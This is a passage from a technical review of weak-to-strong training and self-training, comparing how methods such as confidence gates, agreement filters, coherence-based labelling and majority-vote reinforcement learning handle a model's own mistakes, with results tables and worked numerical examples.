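Repeated rounds can increase both errors and confidence, but they don't always do so. The second student in Zhou and colleagues' experiment lost more right answers than it gained, while EleutherAI's relabelled students showed no consistent change. In Sumit and colleagues' five-round loop, confidence rose much more clearly than the number of errors. However, they tested their models on different questions from those in the training loop, so their results show that confidence spreads to other questions, but not what happened to the mistakes used as labels.

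A model can also start making new errors on other questions while its score on familiar ones stays stable. *Progress or Regress?* (2024) found that repeated self-improvement could raise language models' accuracy on a first attempt but make their solutions less varied and lower their performance on unfamiliar kinds of problems.

Starting each round from the same pretrained model, as EleutherAI did, may limit the build-up. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) gave models traits such as sycophancy or superstitious optimism, then trained each generation on the previous one's output. When every round started from the original model, the traits mostly persisted or faded. In their tests with generated documents, a trait grew markedly in only 12 of 270 trials.

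Traits grew reliably when each round continued from the previous round's weights and trained the model to prefer its latest responses over the original model's. Restarting each round from the original model mostly stopped this growth, even with the same kind of comparison. These traits aren't factual mistakes, and rewarding distance from the original model pushes the model harder than relabelling does. Still, the result suggests that repeated training is more dangerous when each round inherits the last round's parameters as well as its labels. Reinforcement learning that repeatedly rewards a model's majority answer also carries over both parameters and labels from round to round.

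Restarting each round from the student's initial parameters removes the confidence it learned in earlier rounds, but it can't restore correct labels that relabelling has overwritten unless someone has kept the original weak labels.

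## Letting the student label only what it seems to know

Experimenters can use the student's answers as labels only on items that it probably gets right, and keep the weak labels on the rest. This requires a gate, a rule that decides for each item whether the student's answer replaces the weak label. A gate limits confirmation bias only if it can reject confident wrong answers.

### A classifier for what the student knows

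Lang, Huang and Li (2026), in *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, train a classifier to act as the gate. They call its output P(IK), for the probability that "I know" the answer. The method has four steps:

1. *Collect right and wrong answers.* The student answers questions from a dataset with true labels. Each question is marked "know" if the student got it right and "don't know" if it didn't.
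2. *Train the classifier.* The student gets a second output, which learns to predict these marks.
3. *Choose the labels.* On the weakly labelled task, the student's answer replaces the weak label if P(IK) is above 0.8. Otherwise the weak label stays.
4. *Smooth the remaining weak labels.* Each one moves slightly towards the labels of similar items in the same batch.

The classifier needs true answers, but they can come from a different task. In the main tests they came from ARC, a set of school science questions. The classifier trains while the student learns the task, and the procedure sorts the items again in every batch. An untrained classifier probably lets few items through, which would act like a warm-up.

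For a weak label *w*, smoothing gives

new label = 0.9w + 0.1n

where *n* is an average over the batch in which the most similar items count most. A weak label of 0.9 with an *n* of 0.1 becomes 0.82. Even when *n* is 0, smoothing reverses only weak "yes" labels below 0.556, so it can correct hesitant supervisor errors but not confident ones.

In terms of the confidence loss, this method sets the mixing weight α to 1 on items that pass the gate and to 0 on the others. Once an answer passes, the weak label for that item can't correct it, however confident the supervisor is.

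### What the gate adds

Lang and colleagues used Qwen-14B as the student, with either GPT-2 or Qwen-1.8B as the supervisor. They tested three of the original yes-or-no tasks: science questions (SciQ), questions about a passage (BoolQ) and common-sense reading comprehension (CosmosQA). The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Supervisor and task | Supervisor | Plain training | Confidence loss | Selective training | True labels |
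|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, SciQ | 64.7 | 77.9 | 82.2 | 83.3 | 93.4 |
| GPT-2, BoolQ | 64.9 | 65.9 | 62.2 | 68.6 | 89.9 |
| GPT-2, CosmosQA | 67.2 | 72.0 | 73.4 | 75.1 | 89.7 |
| Qwen-1.8B, SciQ | 83.8 | 88.1 | 89.5 | 90.6 | 93.4 |
| Qwen-1.8B, BoolQ | 78.9 | 80.9 | 82.5 | 83.4 | 89.9 |
| Qwen-1.8B, CosmosQA | 79.1 | 81.4 | 81.3 | 83.9 | 89.7 |

Selective training beat plain training by 2.5 to 5.4 points and the confidence loss by 0.9 to 6.4 points. The 6.4-point gain was on BoolQ with GPT-2, where the student trained with the confidence loss was less accurate than its supervisor.

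The comparison is uneven because only selective training used true labels from ARC. One control experiment shows how much this matters. Lang and colleagues trained the classifier on ARC as usual but ignored its decisions, so the student learned the task from the weak labels alone. The next table uses this control to split selective training's percentage-point gain over plain training with the Qwen-1.8B supervisor.

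| Added step | SciQ | BoolQ | CosmosQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training the classifier on ARC | 1.88 | 1.71 | 0.90 |
| Using the student's answers on items that pass | 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.85 |
| Smoothing the remaining weak labels | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.73 |
| **Total gain** | **2.50** | **2.54** | **2.48** |

On SciQ and BoolQ, most of the gain came from the extra training on ARC. Letting the student label items added less than a point on every task. Adding the steps in another order might divide the gain differently, and differences this small could partly be chance, but the results are only weak evidence that the student's labels helped much.

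The classifier also lost accuracy on new tasks. The table shows its AUROC, which measures how well P(IK) ranks the questions the student gets right above those it gets wrong. Guessing would score 50%.

| Task | Classifier trained on the same task | Classifier trained on ARC |
|---|---|---|
| SciQ | 92.1% | 89.3% |
| BoolQ | 85.1% | 79.0% |
| CosmosQA | 88.0% | 79.9% |
| Winogrande (resolving ambiguous pronouns) | 73.4% | 63.6% |
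| GSM8K (arithmetic word problems) | 69.3% | 47.7% |

The classifier trained on science questions worked well on other science questions but was no use on arithmetic. This is a serious limit for weak-to-strong training, where the tasks of most interest are hard ones without known answers. AUROC also describes the whole ranking, so even a high value doesn't give the error rate among items above the 0.8 threshold.

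### Filtering by agreement, then relabelling

Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?*, use a gate that needs no true answers. It measures confidence by agreement among repeated answers to the same question:

1. The weak supervisor answers each question ten times, with its reasoning written out. If the most common answer appears often enough, the question and answer go into the training set.
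2. A strong model trains on this set.
3. The trained student answers the discarded questions several times each, and its most common answer joins the training set if it also appears often enough.
4. The original strong model trains again, this time on both groups of answers.

The second round of labelling makes up for the hard questions lost in the first, where a strict filter removes them along with many wrong labels. On one dataset that grades difficulty from 1 to 5, the average difficulty of the remaining questions fell from 3.48 to 2.66 as the filter's threshold rose.

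Shi and colleagues tested Llama 3 70B with an 8B supervisor and DeepSeek 67B with a 7B supervisor on GSM8K and on MATH, a set of harder competition problems. The table gives accuracy in per cent at the best thresholds they tried.

| Student and test | Supervisor | Plain training | First stage | Both stages | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, GSM8K | 74.8 | 75.2 | 80.3 | 81.5 | 80.4 |
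| Llama 3, MATH | 23.8 | 27.2 | 34.4 | 35.2 | 33.2 |
| DeepSeek, GSM8K | 48.4 | 62.4 | 71.1 | 72.9 | 75.7 |
| DeepSeek, MATH | 11.4 | 16.8 | 21.2 | 21.8 | 19.6 |

The full method's performance gap recovered (PGR) ranged from 90% to 127%. Three of the four students beat the model trained on true labels, perhaps because the supervisor's written reasoning was better training data than the datasets' own solutions.

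Most of the improvement came in the first stage, before the student labelled anything. The second stage added between 0.6 and 1.8 points. On the 500-question MATH test, that meant four more right answers for Llama 3 and three more for DeepSeek.

Results were less favourable with other thresholds. For Llama 3 on GSM8K, the second stage helped in all 16 combinations of thresholds, but on MATH it left the student less accurate than the first stage alone in 11 of 15. This may be because the answers the student repeats are usually right on easier problems, like those in GSM8K, and often wrong on harder ones, like those in MATH. Finding thresholds that work also requires true answers to check the student's against.

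The filter still helped. When Shi and colleagues let Llama 3 relabel the discarded GSM8K questions without it, accuracy fell by up to 1.2 points or stayed the same. With the filter, at the best second-stage thresholds, accuracy rose by 0.7 to 1.9 points.

Both methods were tested on SciQ with Qwen-1.8B supervising Qwen-14B. The two-stage method raised accuracy from 88.6% under plain training to 89.7%, about the same as the 89.5% that Lang and colleagues measured for the confidence loss. Selective training reached 90.6% with the help of ARC's true labels.

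### The mistakes that pass

Suppose the gate accepts 600 of the student's answers on 1,000 items, and 90% of those answers are right. The training data then gains 540 correct labels and 60 of the student's errors. The harm from these errors depends partly on how many of those 60 items the weak supervisor had labeled correctly. The table assumes the two models make their mistakes independently.

| Supervisor's accuracy on the 600 items | Supervisor errors replaced by right answers | Right weak labels replaced by own errors | Change in right labels |
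|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 162 | 42 | +120 |
| 80% | 108 | 48 | +60 |
| 90% | 54 | 54 | 0 |

If the two models tend to fail on the same items, the values in both middle columns fall by the same amount and the last column doesn't change. At 80%, for example, the supervisor might have been right on only 20 of the student's 60 errors. The gate would destroy 20 corrections instead of 48, but it would also remove 28 fewer supervisor errors. The other 40 items would have wrong labels with or without the gate.

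The student's answers only help where they are more accurate than the labels they replace, so a gate that is right 90% of the time may achieve nothing. Items the student can answer are probably easy, so the supervisor is likely to do better on them than on the whole dataset. Qwen-1.8B already gets 83.8% of SciQ right and could be close to 90% on the easier part, which might explain why the student's answers added only a quarter of a point there.

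The two-stage method has an advantage here because it replaces a weak label only when the supervisor's own answers disagreed, and such labels are less often right. If the supervisor is right on 40% of them, 60 student errors would overwrite about 24 correct labels, under the same assumption of independence. Lang and colleagues' gate doesn't use the supervisor's confidence, so it can discard a correct weak label even when the supervisor was confident in it.

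Neither paper reports how many of the student's wrong answers passed the gate, or how often the weak label was right on those items. Both teams used datasets with true answers, so they could have counted. Without these counts, their accuracy gains show only that the methods helped on balance.

### Confidence or true answers

If a student gives the same wrong answer ten times out of ten, that answer will pass any filter based on agreement. Raising the threshold removes less confident mistakes but keeps the most confident ones. Selecting by confidence caused a similar problem over repeated rounds, making the trivia model more confident than random selection did.

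A gate trained on true answers can do better because it uses information from outside the student. If the student is often confident and wrong about some kind of question, the labelled examples can teach the gate to reject such answers. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports that classifiers using a language model's internal activations separated right answers from wrong ones when trained on correctness labels, but failed when trained to predict semantic entropy, a measure of how much the meaning of a model's answers varies. The link between semantic entropy and correctness was especially weak on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions that models state confidently.

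Yu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Getting the Parameters Right*, compared both kinds of gate in self-training, using five models and seven datasets. The models filled in the parameters of tool calls, the commands that a language model sends to other software. Each model first trained on a small set of true answers, then answered a larger set of unlabelled requests. The researchers used different methods to select some of these answers, added them to the true ones and trained the original model on the combined set.

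| Answers added to the true ones | Average accuracy | Cases better than true answers alone |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.6% | – |
| All of the model's answers | 53.9% | not counted here |
| Those the model gave the highest probability | 44.2% | 15 of 35 |
| Those chosen by majority vote | 48.9% | 19 of 35 |
| Those chosen by a classifier trained on true answers | 59.6% | 35 of 35 |

On average, both ways of selecting answers by confidence did worse than adding every answer, and worse than adding none. Wrong labels may not fully explain this. In one case, selecting by probability cut accuracy from 77.0% to 7.1%, which looks more like a breakdown in output format than a build-up of ordinary mistakes. Yu and colleagues ran most settings only once, so single cases like this could also be accidents of training, but the classifier's record of 35 out of 35 is unlikely to be luck.

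Like P(IK), their classifier did worse on datasets it wasn't trained for. Its AUROC fell from 0.986 to 0.77 or lower, so they trained a new classifier for each dataset, using true answers each time.

A small number of true answers can be enough to train a useful filter. In *Scaling LLM Reasoning from Minimal Labels*, Kato, Chu and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier on 200 true answers and used it to filter a small model's solutions to 100,000 maths problems. Training on all the solutions raised accuracy from 25.2% to 25.6%, while training on the 2,911 that the classifier accepted most confidently raised it to 30.1%. Training on 3,000 true answers gave 30.6%. They argue that a separate classifier is more reliable than the model's own confidence, but they did not compare the two.

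In weak-to-strong training, *Trust Functions* makes this comparison for the supervisor's labels instead of the student's. It trains a gate with true answers on one dataset, then uses it to decide which weak labels to trust on another. On multiple-choice questions, a 13-billion-parameter student reached 80.9% with this gate, compared with 75.1% when labels were selected by the supervisor's confidence and 81.2% with true labels. But selection by confidence did slightly better for one of the chess students, and the gate worked less well when the form of the task changed, for example from multiple-choice questions to chess.

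Removing confident mistakes doesn't always help. *MILES* (2026) trains small components that pick instructions from a memory, using a model's most consistent answers as labels. On a set of competition maths problems, keeping only the confident answers that were correct did no better than keeping all the confident ones, probably because it left fewer examples. But these components only choose between instructions, so a wrong label may do less damage than it would when training the language model itself.

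A gate trained on true answers can also miss a confident mistake if its labelled examples include no similar mistakes. Suppose a student has learned a wrong rule that gives the right answer on every labelled question. The gate will learn to treat the rule's answers as knowledge, and will probably accept them on new questions where the rule fails.

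## When the student's mistake is a shared wrong rule

A single wrong rule can cause many of a student's mistakes. Suppose 950 of 1,000 bird photographs show water birds over water or land birds over land, and the other 50 show birds over the opposite background. A student that classifies every bird by its background gets 95% right, and its 50 mistakes all have the same cause. Another student with the same accuracy might make 50 unrelated mistakes, on blurred photographs or odd poses.

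Scattered mistakes should be easier to correct, because similar photographs mostly have right labels, and training on those moves the prediction toward the right label. The background mistakes reinforce one another, because the photographs most like a duck on a lawn show either land birds or other ducks on lawns, and the student labels them all "land bird". Even so, two theoretical papers from Stanford give conditions under which self-training removes wrong labels, and one covers labels that come from a misleading cue.

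### Right labels nearby

Wei, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data*, asked when a model trained on pseudo-labels becomes more accurate than the model that produced them. They call two images neighbours if slightly altered versions of them, such as crops, can coincide. Their result needs three assumptions:

- *Expansion.* Any small set of images from one class has neighbours in that class that are together more than three times as common as the set itself.
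- *Separation.* Images of different classes are almost never neighbours. The share of images for which a slight alteration could change the true class is at most μ.
- *A decent start.* Fewer than a third of the pseudo-labels in any class are wrong.

The training loss rewards agreement with the pseudo-labels and penalises different answers to altered versions of the same image. FixMatch and similar methods use a related penalty. Under these assumptions, the model with the lowest loss satisfies

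final error ≤ 2/(c − 1) × pseudo-label error + 2c/(c − 1) × μ

Here *c* is the expansion factor, or 1 divided by the share of wrong labels in the worst class if that is smaller.

The proof is mostly a counting argument. Take 1,000 photographs of dogs, of which 100 have the wrong label "cat", and let *c* be 6. Suppose the model always gives neighbours the same answer and repeats 40 of the wrong labels. Those 40 photographs belong to a neighbourhood of at least 240 dogs, and the model calls all of them "cat". At most 100 of the 240 have the wrong label, so the model contradicts at least 140 right labels. It also contradicts the 60 wrong labels it didn't repeat, which makes at least 200 in all. A model that called every dog "dog" would contradict only 100 labels, so its loss would be lower.

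The two models tie when the first repeats 20 wrong labels. The theorem therefore allows up to 20 repeated errors and 20 new ones, an error rate of 4%, compared with 10% at the start. This works without anyone knowing which labels are true. The right labels prevail because they outnumber the wrong ones in the neighbourhood of any sizeable group of errors.

The next table shows the formula's results when μ is zero, every class has the same error rate, and *c* is as large as each error rate allows.

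| Wrong pseudo-labels at the start | Guaranteed limit on the final error |
|---|---|
| 5% | 0.5% |
| 10% | 2.2% |
| 20% | 10.0% |
| 30% | 25.7% |
| 33.3% | 33.3% |

The guaranteed improvement shrinks quickly as the starting model gets worse, and it disappears at one third.

A shared wrong rule can break the expansion assumption even when few labels are wrong. If no slight alteration links a duck on a lawn to a duck on a lake, the ducks on lawns have only one another as neighbours. Their expansion factor is then 1, and the right labels on the other ducks can't correct the wrong labels on these. Replacing the background would link the two groups, but someone would first have to suspect that the background was causing the mistakes.

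Wei and colleagues found some evidence for expansion. Typical misclassified images had correctly classified neighbours among all the images that an image generator could produce, although the nearest images in a training set of 100,000 were much further away. This supports the assumption for typical mistakes, but doesn't show that it holds for a whole group of images that share a misleading feature. The theorem also relies on the penalty for inconsistent answers, which the auxiliary confidence loss doesn't include.

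### Unlabelled data that breaks the rule

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2020), in *Self-training Avoids Using Spurious Features Under Domain Shift*, studied misleading cues directly. Researchers call such a cue a spurious feature. In their setting it goes along with the class in the labelled data but has nothing to do with the class in the unlabelled data. The classifier adds up a score from real signals and from the cue, and the sign of the score decides the class. Self-training then relabels the data after every step and pushes each score away from zero, using the loss

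L = e^(−|score|)

Dropping the cue lowers this loss, even though the loss has no explicit term for the cue. In the unlabelled data the cue is unrelated to the class, so it acts like random noise added to the score. Suppose the real signal contributes 2 and the cue adds or subtracts 1 with equal chance. The average loss is then (e⁻³ + e⁻¹)/2 = 0.21, compared with e⁻² = 0.14 without the cue.

If the signal contributes 0, however, the cue lowers the loss from 1 to e⁻¹ ≈ 0.37, so self-training makes the classifier rely on the cue more. With a cue of this size, the two effects balance when the signal contributes about 0.75. If enough examples lie well beyond that point, each step reduces the weight on the cue. Chen and colleagues prove that this weight eventually falls to nearly zero if the starting classifier is reasonably accurate and doesn't rely too heavily on the cue.

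A classifier with good average accuracy can still come to rely more on the cue. In one counterexample, the classifier is right and extremely confident on most examples and undecided on a few. At a score of 10 the loss is about 0.00005, so the confident examples barely affect the weights, and the undecided ones can increase the weight on the cue. To rule this out, the theorem requires the signal to form well-separated clusters in which scores vary smoothly, with examples at intermediate levels of confidence.

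They tested the idea on neural networks, which the theorem doesn't cover. The table gives accuracy on data where the cue was no longer reliable.

| Task and misleading cue | Before self-training | After self-training |
|---|---|---|
| Gender in portraits, hair colour | 81% | 88% |
| Ten digits, colour tied to the digit in 95% of labelled images | 82% | 91% |
| Digits in two groups, colour | 94% | 96% |
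| Ten digits, colour tied to the digit in 97% of labelled images | 72% | 67% |

In the labelled portraits, all the men were blond and none of the women were. Most of the mistakes that self-training corrected were on blond women, men with other hair colours, and people with hats or unusual hairstyles. The unlabelled portraits still had the ordinary correlation between hair colour and gender, so self-training seems able to correct these mistakes even when the cue is not completely independent of the class. The model also kept training on the labelled portraits, which may have helped.

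For the two groups of digits, Chen and colleagues found that self-training corrected mistakes on 349 of 10,000 test images and introduced 86 new ones.

In the last row, the starting model relies too much on the cue. Raising the link between colour and digit from 95% to 97% turned a 9-point gain into a 5-point loss. That network scored 98% on images coloured like its training data, so an experimenter who checked only those would have thought it an excellent starting point. It was wrong on 28% of images like the unlabelled ones. Wei and colleagues' limit applies to the worst class and comes with other assumptions, so this result doesn't contradict it, but an error rate below one third is not a safe rule of thumb.

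If the unlabelled data contained the same strong correlation as the labelled data, the cue would no longer act like noise, so this argument would not imply that the classifier drops it.

### A supervisor that judges by the background

In weak-to-strong training, the wrong rule may come from the supervisor. *Does Weak-to-Strong Generalization Happen Under Spurious Correlations?* (Liu, Dong and Lei, 2026) uses a linear regression model to analyse a supervisor and a student trained on data with a majority group, such as birds on their usual background, and a minority group, such as birds on the unusual one. Both the supervisor and the student could represent the right rule, but the student encoded the groups more simply.

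Let *L* be the minority's share of the supervisor's labelled data, *U* its share of the student's unlabelled data, and *T* its share of the test data. With plenty of unlabelled data, and a student whose representation of the groups has nothing in common with the supervisor's, the errors due to the misleading correlation are proportional to

supervisor: M(T − L)²

student: M(U − L)²

where *M* measures how far apart the groups are in the supervisor's representation. Suppose the supervisor trained on 5% minority examples and the test is balanced. Its term is 0.2025M. A student whose data also has 5% minority examples has a term of 0, while one with balanced data has 0.2025M, so balancing the student's data removes this advantage over the supervisor entirely.

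This is surprising because unlabelled data without the correlation helped in Chen and colleagues' experiments. The results probably differ because Chen and colleagues' classifier kept relabelling its own data as it improved, while in Liu and colleagues' setup a separate supervisor labels everything once. A supervisor that was trained on few unusual examples will tend to label them badly, and a balanced set contains more of them.

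The reverse mismatch is also harmful, because a student that learns from a balanced supervisor but sees mostly typical examples can pick up the background rule from its own data. In tests on four sets of images, students with balanced supervisors gained more when their own data had a larger share of minority examples. When the supervisors were trained on the original imbalanced data, students gained less as their own data became more balanced.

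The proposed remedy trains the student in the usual way, and then again on only the examples where it is most confident. It keeps the weak labels on these examples, so the student's answers never become labels. The second round replaces cross-entropy with

L = (1 − p^q)/q

where *p* is the student's probability for the weak label and *q* is between 0 and 1. As *q* approaches 0, this becomes cross-entropy. Otherwise, the push towards the weak label is *p*^*q* times as strong as under cross-entropy. With *q* at 0.5 and *p* at 0.02, for example, the weak label has only 14% of its usual push. A confident student can therefore largely ignore a weak label that contradicts it. As with the confidence loss, this applies whether the student or the supervisor is wrong.

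Liu and colleagues tried ten pairings of five pretrained image models, training only the final layer of each. The table gives the average relative improvement over ordinary weak-to-strong training.

| Images and misleading feature | Average accuracy | Accuracy on the worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 7.0% | 21.1% |
| BFFHQ (gender, when judging age) | 4.3% | 3.8% |
| BG-COCO (background, when telling cats from dogs) | 7.5% | 7.7% |
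| ImageNet-9 | 11.7% | not defined |

Average accuracy improved in 67 of 70 comparisons. The three failures all paired an imbalanced supervisor with a student that had balanced data, and in each one MAE was either the supervisor or the student.

When the supervisor's data was imbalanced and the student's was balanced, selecting confident examples contributed 2.7 to 5.1 percentage points, and the new loss contributed 0.5 to 1.0. This selection tended to discard minority examples, which made the student's data more like the supervisor's. Accuracy on the worst group still rose, presumably because many minority examples had wrong weak labels.

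These experiments provide less evidence about a student that starts out with its own rule of classifying birds by background. Such a student would be confident on typical birds and might be just as confident when it mislabels a duck on a lawn. If so, the selection would keep that example, and the new loss would weaken the influence of the only label that could correct the student.

### Consistency is not enough

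The extreme case has no supervisor at all, so that the only guide to the right labels is how well they fit together. Collin Burns, the first author of the weak-to-strong paper, had earlier proposed such a method with three colleagues, called contrast-consistent search (CCS). It takes a question such as "Are cats mammals?", appends "Yes" to one copy and "No" to another, and records the language model's internal activations for each. A small classifier reads the activations and gives each version a probability of being true. With *p* for the "Yes" version and *r* for the "No" version, its loss is

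L = (p − (1 − r))² + min(p, r)²

The first term makes the two probabilities add up to 1, and the second keeps them away from 50/50. The hope was that few features of a model other than its knowledge would fit this pattern.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that a classifier can achieve zero loss under contrast-consistent search by tracking any yes-or-no property of the questions. For example, it could give "Yes" a probability of 1 when the question has an even number of letters and 0 otherwise, and do the reverse for "No". Both terms of the loss would then be zero for every question. The property the method finds must therefore depend on which features are most prominent in the activations.

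They tested this by adding distractions to film reviews that the method was supposed to sort into positive and negative:

- *Random words.* They ended half the prompts with "Banana" and half with "Shed". Accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, the level of guessing, and many of the CCS classifiers sorted the prompts perfectly by the added word.
- *A stated opinion.* They added a sentence giving the view of a character called Alice, chosen at random. The classifiers predicted Alice's view instead of the review's.

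In a subtler test, the task was to identify the topic of a text. The prompt showed Alice answering correctly except on texts about companies, which she got wrong because she disliked capitalism. On new texts about companies, almost half of the CCS classifiers, which differed only in their random starting values, followed her wrong answers. They remained accurate on other topics.

This is close to the bird example because one wrong rule decides a whole category and leaves the rest intact. Farquhar and colleagues caution that their classifiers may not have tracked Alice's opinion. In the film test, the classifiers could have been detecting whether the same word, "positive" or "negative", appeared twice. They expect more sophisticated methods to have similar trouble, because a language model has to represent many people's beliefs to predict what they write, and those beliefs are often consistent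 too.

### Labels that predict one another

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, tried to solve this by asking more of the labels. Their method, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), gives a set of labels the score

U = αP − I

Here *I* counts logical contradictions, such as calling two different answers to one sum correct. *P* adds up the log probabilities that a pretrained model gives to each label when it can see all the others, and α sets their relative weight (it is unrelated to the mixing weight). Labels score well if they look like examples of one concept that the model already has. The search for a good set works as follows:

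1. It gives random labels to a few examples, usually eight.
2. It picks an example, which may already have a label, and gives it the label that the model finds most likely in view of the others.
3. It changes other labels where necessary to remove contradictions.
4. It keeps the changes if the score rises. If the score falls, it keeps them with a probability that shrinks as the search goes on.

Because the search revisits old labels, it can correct early mistakes. When all the starting labels were wrong, accuracy on one task fell only moderately. But starting with a label on every example, whether random or from the model's own first guesses, often left the search stuck with poor labels. The other labels easily outweigh a few wrong ones, but a complete set of wrong labels can be consistent enough that the search rejects any single change.

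The table shows accuracy after fine-tuning Llama 3 models on each set of labels, with the best CCS result for comparison.

| Task | Labels from ICM | Labels from people or answer keys | CCS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking maths solutions | 77.0% | 78.1% (true answers) | 67.0% |
| Spotting common misconceptions | 90.9% | 92.0% (true answers) | 63.0% |
| Choosing the more helpful and harmless reply | 68.0% | 65.5% (human labels) | 53.0% |

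Wen, Ankner and colleagues also randomly corrupted true labels until they were only as accurate as ICM's, then gave the model each set as examples in its prompt. The ICM labels gave substantially better results. In OpenAI's experiments, by contrast, random errors had done less harm than a weak supervisor's. The model's own errors may do little harm because they match what it would already predict, so they don't obscure the task. If so, they reduce test accuracy only slightly, but training on them doesn't correct them.

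The good results depend on the pretrained model favouring the right concept. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) makes this explicit by treating coherence as a form of regularisation towards the behaviour that is most probable under the pretrained model. It argues that a pretrained model is the best prior available in practice. If that prior favours a misconception on some question, the regularisation would reinforce the misconception, much as EleutherAI expected endless relabelling to settle on the most salient function.

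### When another concept is more salient

To show where ICM fails, Wen, Ankner and colleagues asked it to choose the better poem in each pair without telling it that "better" meant the one that mentioned the sun. ICM did no better than guessing. The model has some concept of a good poem and may have labeled the poems consistently with it, but nothing in the task indicated that the sun mattered. Anthropic, where much of the work took place, lists this kind of failure as one of the method's two main limitations. The other is that it can't handle long inputs, because many examples have to fit into the prompt.

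The sun test was impossible by design, since the model had no way to learn the preference. A more worrying case is when the model has learned the truth but something else stands out more. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) built datasets to test such cases in *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*. Some contained features more salient than truth, and others had unbalanced training sets, such as ones with mostly correct maths solutions or few malicious computer scripts. The forum version adds questions that the model should be uncertain about, given what it has learned.

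*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) reports that every existing method it evaluated did significantly worse on these datasets than on ordinary ones, including methods trained on easy questions with known answers and then applied to hard ones. The paper also tested combining several label-free classifiers, in the hope that at least one had found the truth, and using easy labelled questions to pick the truthful one. These approaches sometimes helped, but no technique worked reliably on all three challenges.

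A few outside labels can greatly improve accuracy when one wrong rule causes many errors. *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) applied ICM to opinion surveys, with the model answering as people from different countries would. For the three countries where ICM did worst (Nigeria, Indonesia and Britain), the researchers added one human label in each of four splits of the data, for the question on which ICM was least confident. Accuracy rose for all three, and Nigeria's rose by more than 30 points from roughly 50%.

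The coherence score fell at the same time, so the earlier labels had been more coherent but less accurate than the ones that replaced them. The size of the gain is uncertain, because the researchers chose the three worst cases and used a single random seed, and another run might have improved them somewhat anyway. Still, correcting four mistakes could not alone have produced a 30-point gain, so the four labels must have changed how the model labelled many other questions.

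## Reinforcement learning on the model's own majority answer

Internal Coherence Maximization searches for labels that fit together across many questions, while majority voting measures agreement among repeated answers to a single question, as in Shi and colleagues' filter. Reinforcement learning can use this agreement as a reward, making high-reward answers more likely and low-reward answers less likely. If the most common answer is wrong, it gets the reward instead of any rarer correct answer.

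### The majority-vote reward

Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, used this reward to train language models on test questions without the answer key. (The name stands for test-time reinforcement learning.) Training repeats four steps:

1. The model writes 64 solutions to a question, and a program extracts the final answer from each.
2. The most common answer becomes the label.
3. Each of 32 solutions kept for training gets a reward of 1 if its answer matches the label and 0 if it doesn't.
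4. An update makes solutions with above-average rewards more likely and the rest less likely.

Suppose a model writes ten solutions. Five give the same wrong answer, four give the right one, and one gives something else. Solutions that match the majority answer get a reward of 1 and the rest get 0, so the average reward is 0.5. Training weights each solution by its reward minus this average, which is +0.5 for the five majority solutions and −0.5 for the other five, including the four right ones.

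The table shows what percentage of individual solutions were correct before and after this training. AIME and AMC are mathematics competitions, MATH-500 is the 500-question MATH test, and GPQA contains graduate-level science questions.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 7.7 → 15.8 | 28.6 → 48.9 | 32.7 → 73.0 | 24.9 → 26.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9 → 40.2 | 35.6 → 68.1 | 46.7 → 83.4 | 29.1 → 27.7 |
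| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.6 → 10.0 | 23.3 → 32.3 | 48.6 → 63.7 | 30.8 → 34.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 26.9 → 46.7 | 57.8 → 69.1 | 82.3 → 89.3 | 48.1 → 53.0 |

The gains in mathematics were large, though AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so a 27-point gain means about eight more problems solved. The gains on GPQA were small, and one model got slightly worse.

The trained 1.5B model did more than reproduce the original model's majority votes. On AMC, its single solutions were more than 20 percentage points more accurate than the original model's majority vote among 16 solutions. Its own majority votes also became more accurate as it improved.

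Part of the gain may come from the model learning to finish its solutions and state the answer in the expected format, which has little to do with reasoning. Before training, the 1.5B model solved 25.9% of the easiest MATH-500 problems and 22.3% of the hardest, so something other than difficulty was probably limiting its score. After training on the easiest problems alone, it solved 71.2% of them, and its average solution shrank from 2,339 tokens to 624.

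On AIME 2024, the 7B model's majority answer was right for only 37% of questions at the start, yet 92% of the rewards were correct. When the majority answer was wrong, every other wrong answer still correctly received a reward of 0. This happened often because the original model's answers were so scattered that the most common one made up only 16.6% of them.

Despite the 92% figure, an update based on a wrong vote still favours a wrong answer, because every solution that gets a reward of 1 is wrong. The figure also depends on the mistakes being scattered, but in the example with ten solutions, nine of the rewards are incorrect. Wrong votes on different questions might still cancel across a batch. This matters for when such rewards can replace verification, which is the subject of *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026).

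### One question with a wrong majority

Suppose a model gives a wrong answer to some question with probability 0.5, the right answer with probability 0.4, and other answers with probability 0.1. Reinforcement learning usually combines the reward with a penalty for moving away from a reference model:

average reward − β × KL(model, reference)

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's probabilities are from the reference model's, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The probabilities that maximise this expression are

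new probability = reference probability × e^(reward/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. With a reward of 1 for the majority answer and β = 1, the optimum multiplies that answer's probability by *e*, about 2.72, and then rescales everything:

wrong answer: 0.5 × 2.72 / (0.5 × 2.72 + 0.4 + 0.1) = 0.73

right answer: 0.4 / (0.5 × 2.72 + 0.4 + 0.1) = 0.22

If the updated model becomes the reference for the next round, the same multiplication happens again.

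| Rounds | Wrong majority answer | Right answer | Other answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.22 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.04 | 0.01 |

These numbers are an illustration, not measurements. If the majority answer were right, the same rounds would raise accuracy from 50% to 95%.

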